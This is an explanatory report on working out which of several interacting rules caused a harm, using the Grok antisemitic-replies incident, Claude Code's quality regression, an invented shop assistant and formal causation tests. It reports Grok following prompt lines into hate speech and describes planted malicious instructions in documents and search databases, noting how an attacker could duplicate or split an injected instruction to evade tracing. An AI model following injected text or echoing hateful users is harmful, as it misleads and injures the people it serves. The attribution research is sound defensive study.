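# Working out which of several interacting rules caused a harm

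## The problem, and an example used throughout

Causal attribution means tracing an outcome back to whatever produced it. This can be simple when there is a single fault, but it is much harder in a system that runs under many rules at once. A rule here is any instruction, policy, norm or setting that someone can switch off or replace while the rest of the system stays the same. The company behind a chatbot, for example, usually writes a system prompt, a long list of instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and adds filters and settings around it. When the chatbot does harm, often several rules caused it together, and then the question of which rule was the cause has more than one reasonable answer.

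In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler on the social network X. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said the cause was an update that had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. The team ran ablations, which are tests that remove part of a system to see what changes, and named three instructions as the main causes. One was to tell it like it is, without fear of offending "people who are politically correct", another was to reflect the tone of the user's post in the reply, and the third was to answer like a human and keep things engaging.

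That list doesn't settle what caused the harm. One of the lines might have been enough alone, or the line about tone might have been harmless until it was combined with the line about giving offence. Factors outside the prompt may have contributed too. Users supplied the extremist posts that Grok echoed, somebody shipped the update, and Musk said briefly that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds more like a complaint about the model. All of these explanations can be true at once.

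In a milder case from April 2026, the company itself identified the combination. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why the company's coding assistant had been giving worse results. On April 16 Anthropic had added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality, but in the live product the line hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes". Anthropic measured the damage by deleting prompt lines and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Two earlier faults, a lower default reasoning effort and a bug that discarded the model's past reasoning, had affected different users on different dates, so from outside all three problems looked like one vague decline.

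### The credit assignment problem

In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, called this difficulty the credit assignment problem. He was writing about machines that learn from success and failure. A chess program makes an enormous number of internal decisions during a game, but the only feedback is a win or a loss, which doesn't show which decisions deserve the credit. Minsky pointed out that dividing the credit equally works only where the decisions are largely independent of each other, and that machines built on that assumption are correspondingly weak.

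Minsky used a program by a researcher named Friedberg as a cautionary example. The program was supposed to learn to write other programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and strengthened the individual instructions that had been present when a run succeeded. It learned a few extremely simple tasks, but took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky thought that only groups of instructions that work together can earn the credit for a working program, and that scoring instructions one at a time missed this. The same problem arises when several rules together cause a harm and each rule is blamed separately.

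Teams of AI agents have brought this problem back in a new form. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe how an invented fact, a misrouted message or a wrong tool call can pass from one agent to the next until the original error is hard to see. Finding the responsible agent and the decisive step by hand is slow, and it gets slower as the agents' records grow longer.

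### Three questions that sound like one

Someone who asks which rule caused a harm may want to know what to change, who should be held responsible, or what will happen next time. These questions can have different answers, though people often treat them as one.

Anthropic needed to know what to change, and it could easily remove the length cap from the Claude Code prompt without working out how much of the lost quality came from the cap and how much from the other prompt changes. The weeks of clean test results are relevant to whether anyone was at fault, but they make no difference to the repair. Predicting the next failure is a different problem, because a finding about one model may not hold for its successor. Anthropic now plans to test every change to the Claude Code prompt on each model separately.

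*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), a paper on what makes explanations useful, illustrates the last point with Bob, who hears why another house burned down and wants to protect his own. The explanation helps Bob only if the two houses are alike in the relevant ways. Attributing responsibility for the fire that did happen is backward-looking and doesn't depend on Bob's house.

Accident investigators have long separated finding causes from assigning blame. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), the sole objective of an air safety investigation is to prevent future accidents, "without apportioning blame or liability". A cause may be an action, omission, event, condition or a combination of these, and identifying it does not imply fault. Courts can still assign blame in separate proceedings. *Annex 13* (2024), the international standard from ICAO,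 the United Nations' aviation agency, has the same aim.

For railways, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/572* (2020) contains legal definitions that come close to separating the practical questions:

- A *causal factor* is something whose correction or removal would, in all likelihood, have prevented the event. It may be a combination, so an investigator can enter two things together as one cause.
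- A *contributing factor* made the event likelier, sooner or worse, but removing it would not have prevented the event.
- A *systemic factor* is a causal or contributing factor in the organisation, its management, society or regulation that is likely to affect similar events in future.

None of these definitions concerns fault.

The difference between one incident and a rate of incidents matters throughout this report. Philosophers distinguish token causation, which relates particular events, from type causation, which relates kinds of event. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives an example of each: the drought caused the famine, and drowsy driving causes crashes. A rule can raise the rate of harmful replies without having contributed to the particular reply someone is complaining about. The same distinction arises in software testing. *Causality-Based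 Fault Localization* (Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues, 2026) treats the question of why a certain test failed as backward-looking, and so as a question about the actual cause of one event.

Law mostly needs the backward-looking kind, actual causation, because a court has to assign blame for a particular occurrence. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), every existing framework defines general causation precisely, but a universal definition of actual causation has been hard to find, and some researchers have stopped looking for one.

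### Causing a harm and answering for it

The word "responsible" is also ambiguous. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish four senses of it, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility means being a cause. Role-responsibility means having the tasks or duties that go with a position. Legal liability means being open to legal sanction. Moral responsibility covers both being the author of what happened and being open to moral sanction for it.

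Events and facts can be causes, just as people can, so a line in a prompt can be causally responsible for a harm, but it cannot be held accountable for it. Porter and colleagues argue that even a whole AI system cannot be held accountable, because no legal system treats it as a person and because it cannot choose to act differently. If an audit establishes that a rule about tone caused an injury, the auditors still have to find out who wrote the rule, who approved it and what was part of their job. When many people are involved, this may be very hard to settle fairly, which writers on responsibility call the problem of many hands.

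Porter and colleagues treat being a cause as a necessary condition for legal liability and moral responsibility. It is plainly not a sufficient one. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the case of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The treatment caused the death. If the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, the doctor is perhaps not to blame, though a court may care more about what the doctor should have known. The same goes for whoever wrote a harmful prompt line. (Halpern also uses "responsibility" for a purely causal score, so the word needs watching.)

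### Counterfactuals, configurations and baselines

Most claims about causes depend on what would have happened otherwise. A statement about what would have happened, such as "without the length cap, the answer would have been better", is called a counterfactual. Halpern makes counterfactuals exact by describing the world as a set of variables, with equations for how some depend on others. To evaluate a counterfactual, we set a variable by hand, leave every other equation unchanged and work out the result.

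Halpern's standard illustration is a forest fire with two possible sources, lightning (L) and an arsonist's match (MD). Each variable is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. If either source is enough to start the fire (FF), the equation is

FF = max(L, MD).

If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, it is

FF = min(L, MD).

Now suppose there was lightning, a match and a fire. Those facts fit both equations. The equations differ only in what would have happened with only the lightning or only the match, which nobody observed. Similarly, a log of a chatbot's failure may record every rule that was in force but not how those rules worked together.

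The choice of variables also matters. Halpern notes that if a causal model of a patient's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, it can never identify smoking as a cause. Similarly, an audit that considers only prompt lines will never find a fault in the AI model, so it helps to list the other components first. A component is any separable part of the system, such as a model, a filter, a tool or an agent. Rules are components too, as are guardrails, which are meant to prevent or block harmful behaviour.

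For rules, most variables have two values, in force or not in force. A configuration is one choice of which rules are in force, so three rules give eight configurations and ten give 1,024.

"Not in force" also needs a definition. The baseline is whatever replaces a rule when someone removes it, and it could be nothing, a neutral text or the previous version of the rule. For a prompt line, a natural choice is to put nothing in its place. For Claude Code's reasoning setting, the obvious baseline is the earlier default, because the model has to run at some level of effort. Two investigators who use different baselines can find different effects for the same rule and both be right.

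### The support assistant

The following case is invented, figures included. A shop that sells garden and pool chemicals runs a support assistant under three rules:

- **T**: match the user's tone.
- **W**: leave out warnings unless the user asks for them.
- **D**: give exact figures when the user asks for them.

Each of these is reasonable to want. The baseline for each is that the shop deletes the line. Without T the assistant keeps a sober tone, without W it adds warnings where they matter, and without D it gives only general guidance.

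The shop reruns 1,000 recorded conversations under each of the eight configurations. A conversation counts as harmful if the customer goes on to do something dangerous because of the reply. The harm rate v(S) is the number of harmful conversations per 1,000 when exactly the rules in the set S are in force.

| Rules in force (S) | Harm rate v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| T | 0 |
| W | 2 |
| D | 4 |
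| T, W | 2 |
| T, D | 10 |
| W, D | 18 |
| T, W, D | 30 |

Alone, the three rules produce 0, 2 and 4 harmful conversations. Together they produce 30, so most of the harm comes from combinations of rules. Five methods handle these combinations differently, and all of them can be applied to this example: removing rules one at a time, tests of actual causation, degrees of responsibility, the Shapley value and direct measurement of interactions.

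Behind the table are 30 customers who differ in what would have stopped them.

| Conversations | Rules the harm needs | Reply that would have stopped the customer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | W | any reply with a warning |
| 4 | D | a reply without the figure |
| 6 | D, with either T or W | no figure, or a figure with both a warning and a sober tone |
| 6 | W and D | no figure, or a figure with a warning |
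| 12 | T, W and D | no figure, or a figure with either a warning or a sober tone |

With W and D in force and T deleted, everyone except the last group comes to harm, so the rate is 2 + 4 + 6 + 6 = 18. With T and D in force, the rate is 4 + 6 = 10.

This reasoning does not work in reverse, because even a complete table of rates does not show what happened in a particular conversation. Suppose instead that 2 conversations needed W, 4 needed D, 6 needed T and D, 12 needed W and D, and 6 needed all three. The eight rates would be exactly the same, but T and W could not substitute for each other in any conversation.

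The example is simpler than a real system in two ways. Each conversation has the same outcome every time the shop runs it, whereas a language model may give different replies to the same message. Also, none of the rules in the example prevent harm, though real rules often do.

For questions about a particular event, take one of the six conversations that need D with either T or W. A customer in a joking mood asks exactly how much of a product to put in a pool. All three rules are in force. The assistant gives the figure, jokes back and leaves out the warning, and the customer gets hurt. Only a sober reply with a warning, or a reply without the figure, would have stopped this customer. In Halpern's notation, with each rule set to 1 if it is in force and 0 if it is not, the equation for this conversation, "the single incident", is

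harm = min(D, max(T, W)).

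## Removing one rule at a time

The most direct way to find out whether a rule caused a harm is to remove the rule and see whether the harm still happens. For a single event this is the but-for test, which counts a rule as a but-for cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), an employment discrimination case, the US Supreme Court majority said that under this test courts "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

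The single incident at the garden shop is quick to test. All three rules were in force, and the equation was harm = min(D, max(T, W)).

- Without T, harm = min(1, max(0, 1)) = 1. The reply is sober but has no warning, and the customer still gets hurt.
- Without W, harm = min(1, max(1, 0)) = 1. The reply has a warning, but this customer doesn't take a joking warning seriously.
- Without D, harm = min(0, max(1, 1)) = 0. The customer never gets the figure.

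Only D passes. T and W each fail because the other was enough to have the same effect. Removing both would have protected the customer, but a test that removes one rule at a time can't show that.

The but-for test can also identify several causes of one event. In each of the 12 conversations that needed all three rules, every rule passes the test. The Court's example is a crash in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. Each mistake is a but-for cause. In employment law, an employer can't escape liability just by pointing to another factor that contributed. The test works well enough when a court needs to decide whether one factor was a cause. Congress nevertheless loosened it in 1991, so that an employee can sometimes win by showing that sex was a "motivating factor" even if the employer would have made the same decision without it.

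### Effects on the harm rate

For a rate of harm, the equivalent of the but-for test is the leave-one-out effect. For a rule i, it is

v(all) − v(all without i).

An investigator could also start from the other end, with no rules in force, and add rule i alone:

v(i) − v(none).

The shop's figures give very different answers in the two directions.

| Rule | Leave-one-out effect | Effect of adding it alone |
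|---|---|---|
| T | 30 − 18 = 12 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| W | 30 − 10 = 20 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| D | 30 − 2 = 28 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Sum | 60 | 6 |

Harm occurs in 30 of every 1,000 conversations. Adding up the effects of removing each rule on its own gives 60, while adding up the effects of introducing each rule on its own gives 6. The rule about tone appears either harmless or responsible for 12 harmful conversations per 1,000, depending on whether the investigator starts with all the rules or none.

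The list of injured customers shows where the 60 comes from. Because no rule in this example prevents harm and every conversation always ends the same way given the same rules, a rule's leave-one-out effect is the number of conversations in which it passes the but-for test. The 12 conversations that needed all three rules count three times, which makes 36. The 6 that needed W and D count twice, adding 12, and the remaining 12 count once. Adding each rule alone undercounts instead, because it catches only the 6 conversations in which one rule was enough by itself and misses the 24 that needed a combination.

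The same double counting occurs in epidemiology. Epidemiologists often report the share of a disease that would disappear if nobody had a given exposure, which is a leave-one-out effect for a whole population. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) adds up the published shares for deaths from oesophageal cancer: smoking 39.1%, alcohol 31.8%, a diet low in fruit 19.0%, high body mass index 18.6% and chewing tobacco 7.3%. The total is 115.8%, even before counting any other cause.

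A total below 100% can hide the problem too. For oral cancer deaths among men in Taiwan, Lee and Wu attribute 19.7% to smoking only, 18.5% to chewing betel quid only and 27.1% to the two habits together. On those figures, ending smoking would prevent 46.8% of the deaths and ending betel chewing would prevent 45.6%. The sum is a respectable-looking 92.4%, but ending both habits would prevent only 65.3%. (The split rests on assumptions that Lee and Wu call difficult to check.)

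Overdetermination lowers the sum instead. Suppose someone at the shop had pasted rule W into the prompt twice, and the assistant behaved the same with two copies as with one. Deleting either copy would leave the other in place, so each would have an effect of 0, whereas the single line had an effect of 20. Such duplication could easily happen in a long prompt that several teams have edited.

If the rules don't interact, the two columns of the table agree and each adds up to the total harm. Comparing the columns is therefore a way to check for interactions, and for ten rules it takes 22 configurations instead of the 1,024 needed to test every combination. A gap between the columns means that the rules interact. Agreement is weaker evidence that they don't, because interactions in opposite directions can cancel out.

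Neither column shows which rules interact. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) makes this point about a coding agent with four optional components. Adding or removing one component at a time could not separate each component's own effect from the effects of pairs, so the researchers tested a planned selection of eight of the 16 possible combinations.

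### Finding planted text

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) ran into both problems in *TracLLM* while tracing language models' answers back to passages in long documents. Suppose someone asks whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One passage says that Alice is taller than Bob, and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither supports the answer alone, so giving the model one passage at a time identifies neither. Now suppose someone asks when the second season of the television series *Andor* comes out. A genuine passage gives the date, and a planted instruction tells the model to output the same date. Deleting either one barely affects the output, so leave-one-out identifies neither.

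They then compared the methods on planted text. In one experiment they inserted the same malicious instruction five times into each of 100 documents from each of three collections, cut the documents into passages of 100 words and had each method pick out the passages behind the model's wrong answer. Planted text appeared in 17% to 21% of the passages that leave-one-out picked, and in 94% to 98% of those picked by the method that tries each passage alone. In a second experiment they planted false texts in a database that the model searched, and the figures were 24% to 34% for leave-one-out and 75% to 87% for trying each passage alone.

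That test is about as hard as possible for leave-one-out and easy for its rival, because there were several planted texts and each was generally enough by itself. An attacker can defeat leave-one-out by writing the harmful instruction twice, and could defeat the rival just as easily by splitting the instruction in two. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one text gives Bob's favourite phrase and another is an instruction to output Bob's favourite phrase. So neither method is safe against an attacker who knows that the investigator is using it.

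The paper's own tool, TracLLM, divides the passages into groups, scores each group, keeps the best-scoring ones, splits those in half and repeats until only single passages remain. It can score a group by averaging its effect over different orders of adding the groups, which lets it find passages that work only together. In the first experiment it was almost exactly as precise as testing each passage alone and took roughly a hundred times as long. The extra computation would be worthwhile where passages work only in combination, but the planted texts in that experiment each worked alone.

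### Three lines in Grok's instructions

xAI's investigation of Grok in July 2025 is the best-known use of deletion to explain a chatbot's bad behaviour. It is also hard to assess, because xAI published its conclusions and almost none of its evidence.

According to the statement Engadget quoted, the old instructions returned to use at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, and the team noticed bad replies the next morning. The team's ablations pointed to the three lines about giving offence, reflecting a post's tone and replying like a human.

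xAI also described what it thought the lines had done. They led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings a user had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. The line about tone in particular made Grok put consistency with earlier posts ahead of refusing an unsavoury request. xAI then removed the deprecated code, reworked the whole system and published the new prompt.

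The worst replies came within a day of the old instructions' return, which is reasonable evidence that the instructions as a group caused them. It isn't conclusive, because Musk had announced another update to Grok a few days before.

The case against the three individual lines is much thinner. xAI did not publish how often Grok produced such replies with all the lines in place, how often it did so without each one, or which combinations the team tried. At least three situations fit the statement:

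- The harm needed all three lines. Deleting any one of them would have stopped it, and a leave-one-out test would have flagged all three.
- Any one line was enough. A leave-one-out test would have flagged none of them, and the team must have deleted several together or tried them separately.
- One line did most of the damage and the other two made it somewhat worse.

An engineer who plans to delete all three lines can ignore the difference, but it matters a lot to another company that wants its chatbot to match a user's tone and wants to know whether that is dangerous without the line about giving offence.

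The repair doesn't show which instructions caused the harm, because xAI removed the whole block of old instructions and rebuilt the system around it at the same time. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises investigators who have changed several things at once to report the combined effect and not attribute it to any one change.

xAI also blamed the prompt and not the underlying language model. Deleting prompt lines can't test that claim, because the model stays the same in every run. A model with different training might have followed the same three lines without praising Hitler. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out that xAI has disclosed little about Grok's training data or alignment methods, so outsiders can't check. The revised prompt still told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims,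 provided it could substantiate them. And Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting from users, which fits poorly with an explanation that relies so much on Grok echoing them.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic published more about its investigation of Claude Code in the spring of 2026, including when each of the three faults began and ended.

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
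|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length-limit line in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic had cut the reasoning effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface appeared frozen. The bug came from an attempt to make resuming an old session cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but it kept clearing it every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

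Both faults were active from March 26 to April 7. Anthropic restored the higher effort setting on April 7, but the bug remained for three more days. A user affected by both would still have had bad sessions after the change, and could reasonably have concluded that the effort setting was not a cause. Overdetermination like this makes a correct repair look as if it failed.

Removing a rule to test its effect works only if the fault appears in the system being tested, and Anthropic also had trouble reproducing the bug. It occurred only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One was an internal test of how the servers queued messages. The other changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers used. Finding the cause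 took more than a week. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that much of Anthropic's staff had been using different builds from the public's.

The length limit is the closest of the three to the shop's problem. It passed the early tests, but later, broader tests showed a 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic blames the line together with other prompt changes, so the line may have been harmful only in combination with them. Because the tests had also changed, it is also possible that the line had been doing damage all along and the original tests were too narrow to detect it. Running the new tests on the old prompt would help to separate the two explanations, but Anthropic has not published such a comparison or named the other prompt changes. It also did not give the number of evaluations, so chance is hard to rule out, although the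 matching drop in two models makes it less likely.

InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic announced the reversal. The user wrote a script to counteract five bad habits before each edit, and the results improved. InfoQ takes the improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, which seems too generous because the script changed five things at once. If the user was right about the leftover instructions, deleting one line had not removed the rule.

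### What else a deletion changes

Removing a rule from the shop's table changes nothing else, but deleting a line from a real prompt also shortens the prompt, moves every later line up and can change how the model interprets what is left.

Lawyers have a similar difficulty with changing "one thing". In *Bostock*, an employer had fired a man for being gay, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether he lost his job because of his sex. The Court imagined a woman in his place who was also attracted to men. She would have kept her job, so his sex was a but-for cause. An employer who fires both gay men and lesbians could object that the right comparison is with a lesbian, who would also have lost her job. The Court rejected that defence. Both comparisons change the employee's sex, but the first holds attraction to men fixed while the second holds being gay fixed, and the answer depends on which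 comparison we choose.

Removal also takes many forms in machine learning. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) found that 26 existing methods for explaining a model's behaviour work by removing parts of its input. The methods differ in how they remove a part, which behaviour they measure and how they summarise the result. If auditors report only that they removed a line, they leave out most of their method.

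Deleting one requirement can change how a model uses another, as a small test in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) illustrates. The researchers gave a model a word problem about two people doing a 360-piece puzzle and asked for the time in hours. The model correctly answered 1 in all five samples. When they deleted the requirement to convert to hours, the model usually answered 60, the number of minutes, but one of the five answers was 30 because the model followed a remaining instruction about a smaller number.

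*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that models' compliance with an instruction also depends on its place in the list. Claude and Gemini models complied unusually well with the 19th instruction and much less well with the 20th. That difference may be a quirk of the test prompts. But if it held in a product, deleting any earlier line would move the 20th instruction into 19th place and improve compliance with it, and the deleted line would wrongly appear to have suppressed it. Nearly all the models also did worse once a prompt had more than 15 instructions, so near that point removing almost any line might help.

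The effects of moving rules to another part of the input are hard to predict. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that moving the same block of 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash.

The evidence on length is mixed. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as inputs grew longer, and that some loss remained even when whitespace replaced the irrelevant text. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes part of this. With ordinary filler text in a 32,000-token input (tokens are the pieces of words that models read), a model's accuracy on a retrieval task stayed at 96% to 99%. Masking the same filler, so that the model could not attend to it, cut accuracy to about half.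 Visible whitespace also lowered accuracy. An auditor who wants to keep a prompt's length constant should therefore replace deleted text with neutral prose rather than blank space. Deleting a single line of a few dozen words probably has little effect through length alone.

Replacing a line with a different version can affect compliance through phrasing as well as meaning. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared equivalent wordings of instructions to produce an exact count of something. Across nine models, a longer wording lowered compliance by 6.7 points, and one that put the target later in the sentence lowered it by 18.2. If the shop replaced "leave out warnings" with a milder line, part of any change in the harm rate could come from the new line's grammar.

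The most useful precaution is a control deletion, in which an auditor separately deletes an innocuous line of similar length near the suspect rule and compares the results. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) reports a similar comparison using skills, which are files of written instructions for AI agents. The researchers deleted about a quarter of each file in two ways, removing the same number of words each time. Deleting material that models had not come up with when writing such files themselves lowered the agents' success rate by 4.6 points, while deleting material that models had come up with raised it by 0.6 points, so length can't explain the difference.

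### Deciding what to drop

Leave-one-out shows what would happen if we dropped one rule now and left everything else alone. If the shop can delete only one line, deleting D leaves 2 harmful conversations per 1,000, deleting W leaves 10 and deleting T leaves 18. The shop may still prefer to delete W, since customers presumably like exact figures.

The result depends on the test conversations. Jarmak describes a candidate task for testing a software tool that had seemed suitable but was useless for the comparison, because the agent worked for 41 turns without using the tool. Likewise, a conversation in which nobody asks for a figure doesn't test D, and a test set full of such conversations would make D look safe.

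The measured effects also stop being accurate once the shop deletes a line. After it deletes D, the effect of removing T drops from 12 to 0 and the effect of removing W drops from 20 to 2. The shop can't plan two deletions by adding the original effects together, either. Removing both T and W would prevent 26 of the 30 harmful conversations, but their separate effects add up to 12 + 20 = 32. The shop has to test the pair, or delete one line and measure again.

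Dividing each leave-one-out effect by the sum of the effects gives percentages, but they are not a reliable way to divide responsibility. For the shop, they are T 20%, W 33% and D 47%. If someone pastes W into the prompt a second time, they become T 30%, D 70% and 0% for each copy of W, although the assistant behaves exactly as before and the same 30 customers get hurt.

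## Finding causes when another rule would have done the same

The but-for test fails whenever something else would have produced the same harm. In the single incident, which was a case of overdetermination, the test identified only D as a cause, because if either T or W had been absent, the other would still have led to the harm. The test also fails in cases of pre-emption, where one cause produces the harm and so prevents a backup from producing it.

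Suppose the garden shop also has an agent that handles refunds under two rules. The quick rule is to approve requests from long-standing customers at once, and the backup rule is to approve any request that has been open for a minute. A thief with a stolen account asks for a refund, the agent approves it under the quick rule, and the shop loses the money. Without the quick rule, the agent would have paid a minute later under the backup rule, and without the backup rule, it would still have paid under the quick rule. Neither rule is a but-for cause, although most people would say the quick rule caused the loss and the backup rule had nothing to do with it.

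### The NESS test

The best-known legal alternative is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described the idea, and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed it. A condition counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were all present and together sufficient for the harm, and the set would not have been sufficient without it.

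For the single incident, this means looking for sets of rules that guaranteed the harm whatever the remaining rule was.

- {D, T} is sufficient. The customer gets the figure with a joke, and comes to harm with or without a warning. Neither rule is sufficient alone.
- {D, W} is sufficient. The customer gets the figure without a warning, and comes to harm whatever the tone. Again, neither rule is sufficient alone.
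- {D, T, W} is sufficient too, but it would still be sufficient without T or without W, so it adds no new causes.

All three rules therefore count as causes. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) explains that Wright calls this weak necessity, as opposed to the strong necessity of the but-for test. T only has to be necessary within one sufficient set, so the existence of {D, W} doesn't count against it. Duplication is no longer a problem either, because if someone pastes W into the prompt twice, each copy forms a sufficient set with D and is therefore a cause.

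Across the shop's 30 harmful conversations, the two tests give these counts:

| Rule | Conversations where it is a but-for cause | Conversations where it is a NESS cause |
|---|---|---|
| T | 12 | 18 |
| W | 20 | 26 |
| D | 28 | 28 |

The difference comes from the six conversations that needed D with either T or W. The shop can't calculate the NESS counts from its harm rates alone, because the alternative list of customers has the same eight rates but would give counts of 12, 20 and 28.

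### What "sufficient" means

The refund is a harder case. The backup rule was in force and the thief's request had arrived, and together those conditions seem to guarantee payment. If they do, the backup rule is a NESS cause of the refund, even though the agent never approved the refund under that rule.

Halpern raises the same difficulty with one of Wright's own cases. Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for Pamela's death, which would make the poisoning a cause of it. Wright answers that the poison was a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. Halpern agrees that this matters but doesn't see how it solves the problem, since Pamela dies either way and adding the condition doesn't make the set of conditions any more sufficient. And if the set does need more conditions,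 it is hard to know where to stop, since perhaps it should also include the facts that Pamela was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote.

Wright distinguishes causal sufficiency from logical sufficiency. Conditions are causally sufficient only if the harm follows from them through causal laws, which run from cause to effect. That seems right, but it still requires an explanation of what a causal law is. If that explanation depends on already knowing what caused what, the test is circular.

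### An equation for every step

Structural equations offer a way out. The single incident had just one equation, linking the rules directly to the harm. A fuller model has an equation for every variable that depends on others, including the steps in between. For the refund, let Q and B be 1 if the quick rule and the backup rule are in force. Let QF and BF be 1 if the agent approves the refund under the quick rule and under the backup rule. Let R be 1 if the thief gets the money. Then

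QF = Q

BF = min(B, 1 − QF)

R = max(QF, BF).

The second equation means the agent uses the backup rule only if it hasn't already approved the refund under the quick rule. Both rules were in force, so QF = 1, BF = 0 and R = 1.

Beckers treats such equations as statements of causal laws, and requires a chain of steps from a rule to the harm, each sufficient for the next. The quick rule being in force was sufficient for approval under it, and that approval was sufficient for payment, so the quick rule is a cause. No such chain starts from the backup rule, because the agent never approved anything under it.

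The equations are themselves causal, so the account may again seem circular. Halpern replies that they describe the effects of interventions, not the causes of particular events. The shop can delete the quick rule and see what its agent does without first deciding what caused last week's loss. This reply works particularly well for software because engineers can usually run the experiment, which is impossible in Pamela's case.

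Chains create a problem, though. Suppose the quick rule had been off and the agent had paid under the backup rule. The absence of the quick rule would have led to the backup approval, which would have led to the payment, so that absence would count as a cause of the refund. But with the quick rule on, the agent would have paid the thief even sooner. Beckers calls the equivalent result in another example unacceptable and adds a counterfactual condition to remove it. The suspected cause must have led to the harm along a route, and its alternative must not have led to the harm along all or part of that same route.

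### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, kept the but-for test and changed the circumstances in which an investigator applies it. *Counterfactual Spaces* describes their definitions as still the most influential account of actual causation. They published the first version in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. Every version has three conditions:

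- AC1: the suspected cause and the harm both happened.
- AC2: changing the suspected cause would have prevented the harm, in some permitted set of circumstances.
- AC3: the suspected cause contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing caused it too.

The versions differ over AC2. In the 2005 version, the investigator may change other variables to create a contingency, a situation that didn't occur but in which the suspected cause makes a difference. To show that T caused the harm in the single incident, the investigator uses the contingency in which W is switched off.

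- With T = 0 and W = 0, harm = min(1, max(0, 0)) = 0.
- With T = 1 and W = 0, harm = min(1, max(1, 0)) = 1.

With W switched off, the harm depends on T, so T passes the first half of AC2. The second half guards against far-fetched contingencies. It requires that the harm still occur with the suspected cause in place, even if the investigator makes only some of the changes in the contingency or returns any variables on the path from cause to harm to their actual values. T passes this half too, because with T and D in force the customer gets hurt whether W is on or off. W is a cause by the same argument, with T switched off. D is a but-for cause, so it needs no contingency, and every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions.

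The requirement to consider making only some of the changes came from a counterexample. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots another gun. In this case, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills the prisoner. Under the 2001 version, A's loading the gun is a cause of death, because it would have made the difference if B had shot and C had not. Under the 2005 version, the investigator must also consider what happens if C is stopped and B still doesn't shoot. The prisoner then survives even though A loaded the gun, so A's action is not a cause. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, note that this stricter condition also gives more intuitive results when finding the code responsible for a program not meeting its specification.

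The 2015 version no longer allows invented contingencies, so the investigator may hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. W was on, so it must stay on when T is tested alone, and with W on, T makes no difference. T alone is therefore not a cause, and neither is W. Switching both off gives min(1, max(0, 0)) = 0, so T and W are jointly a cause. D is a cause by itself.

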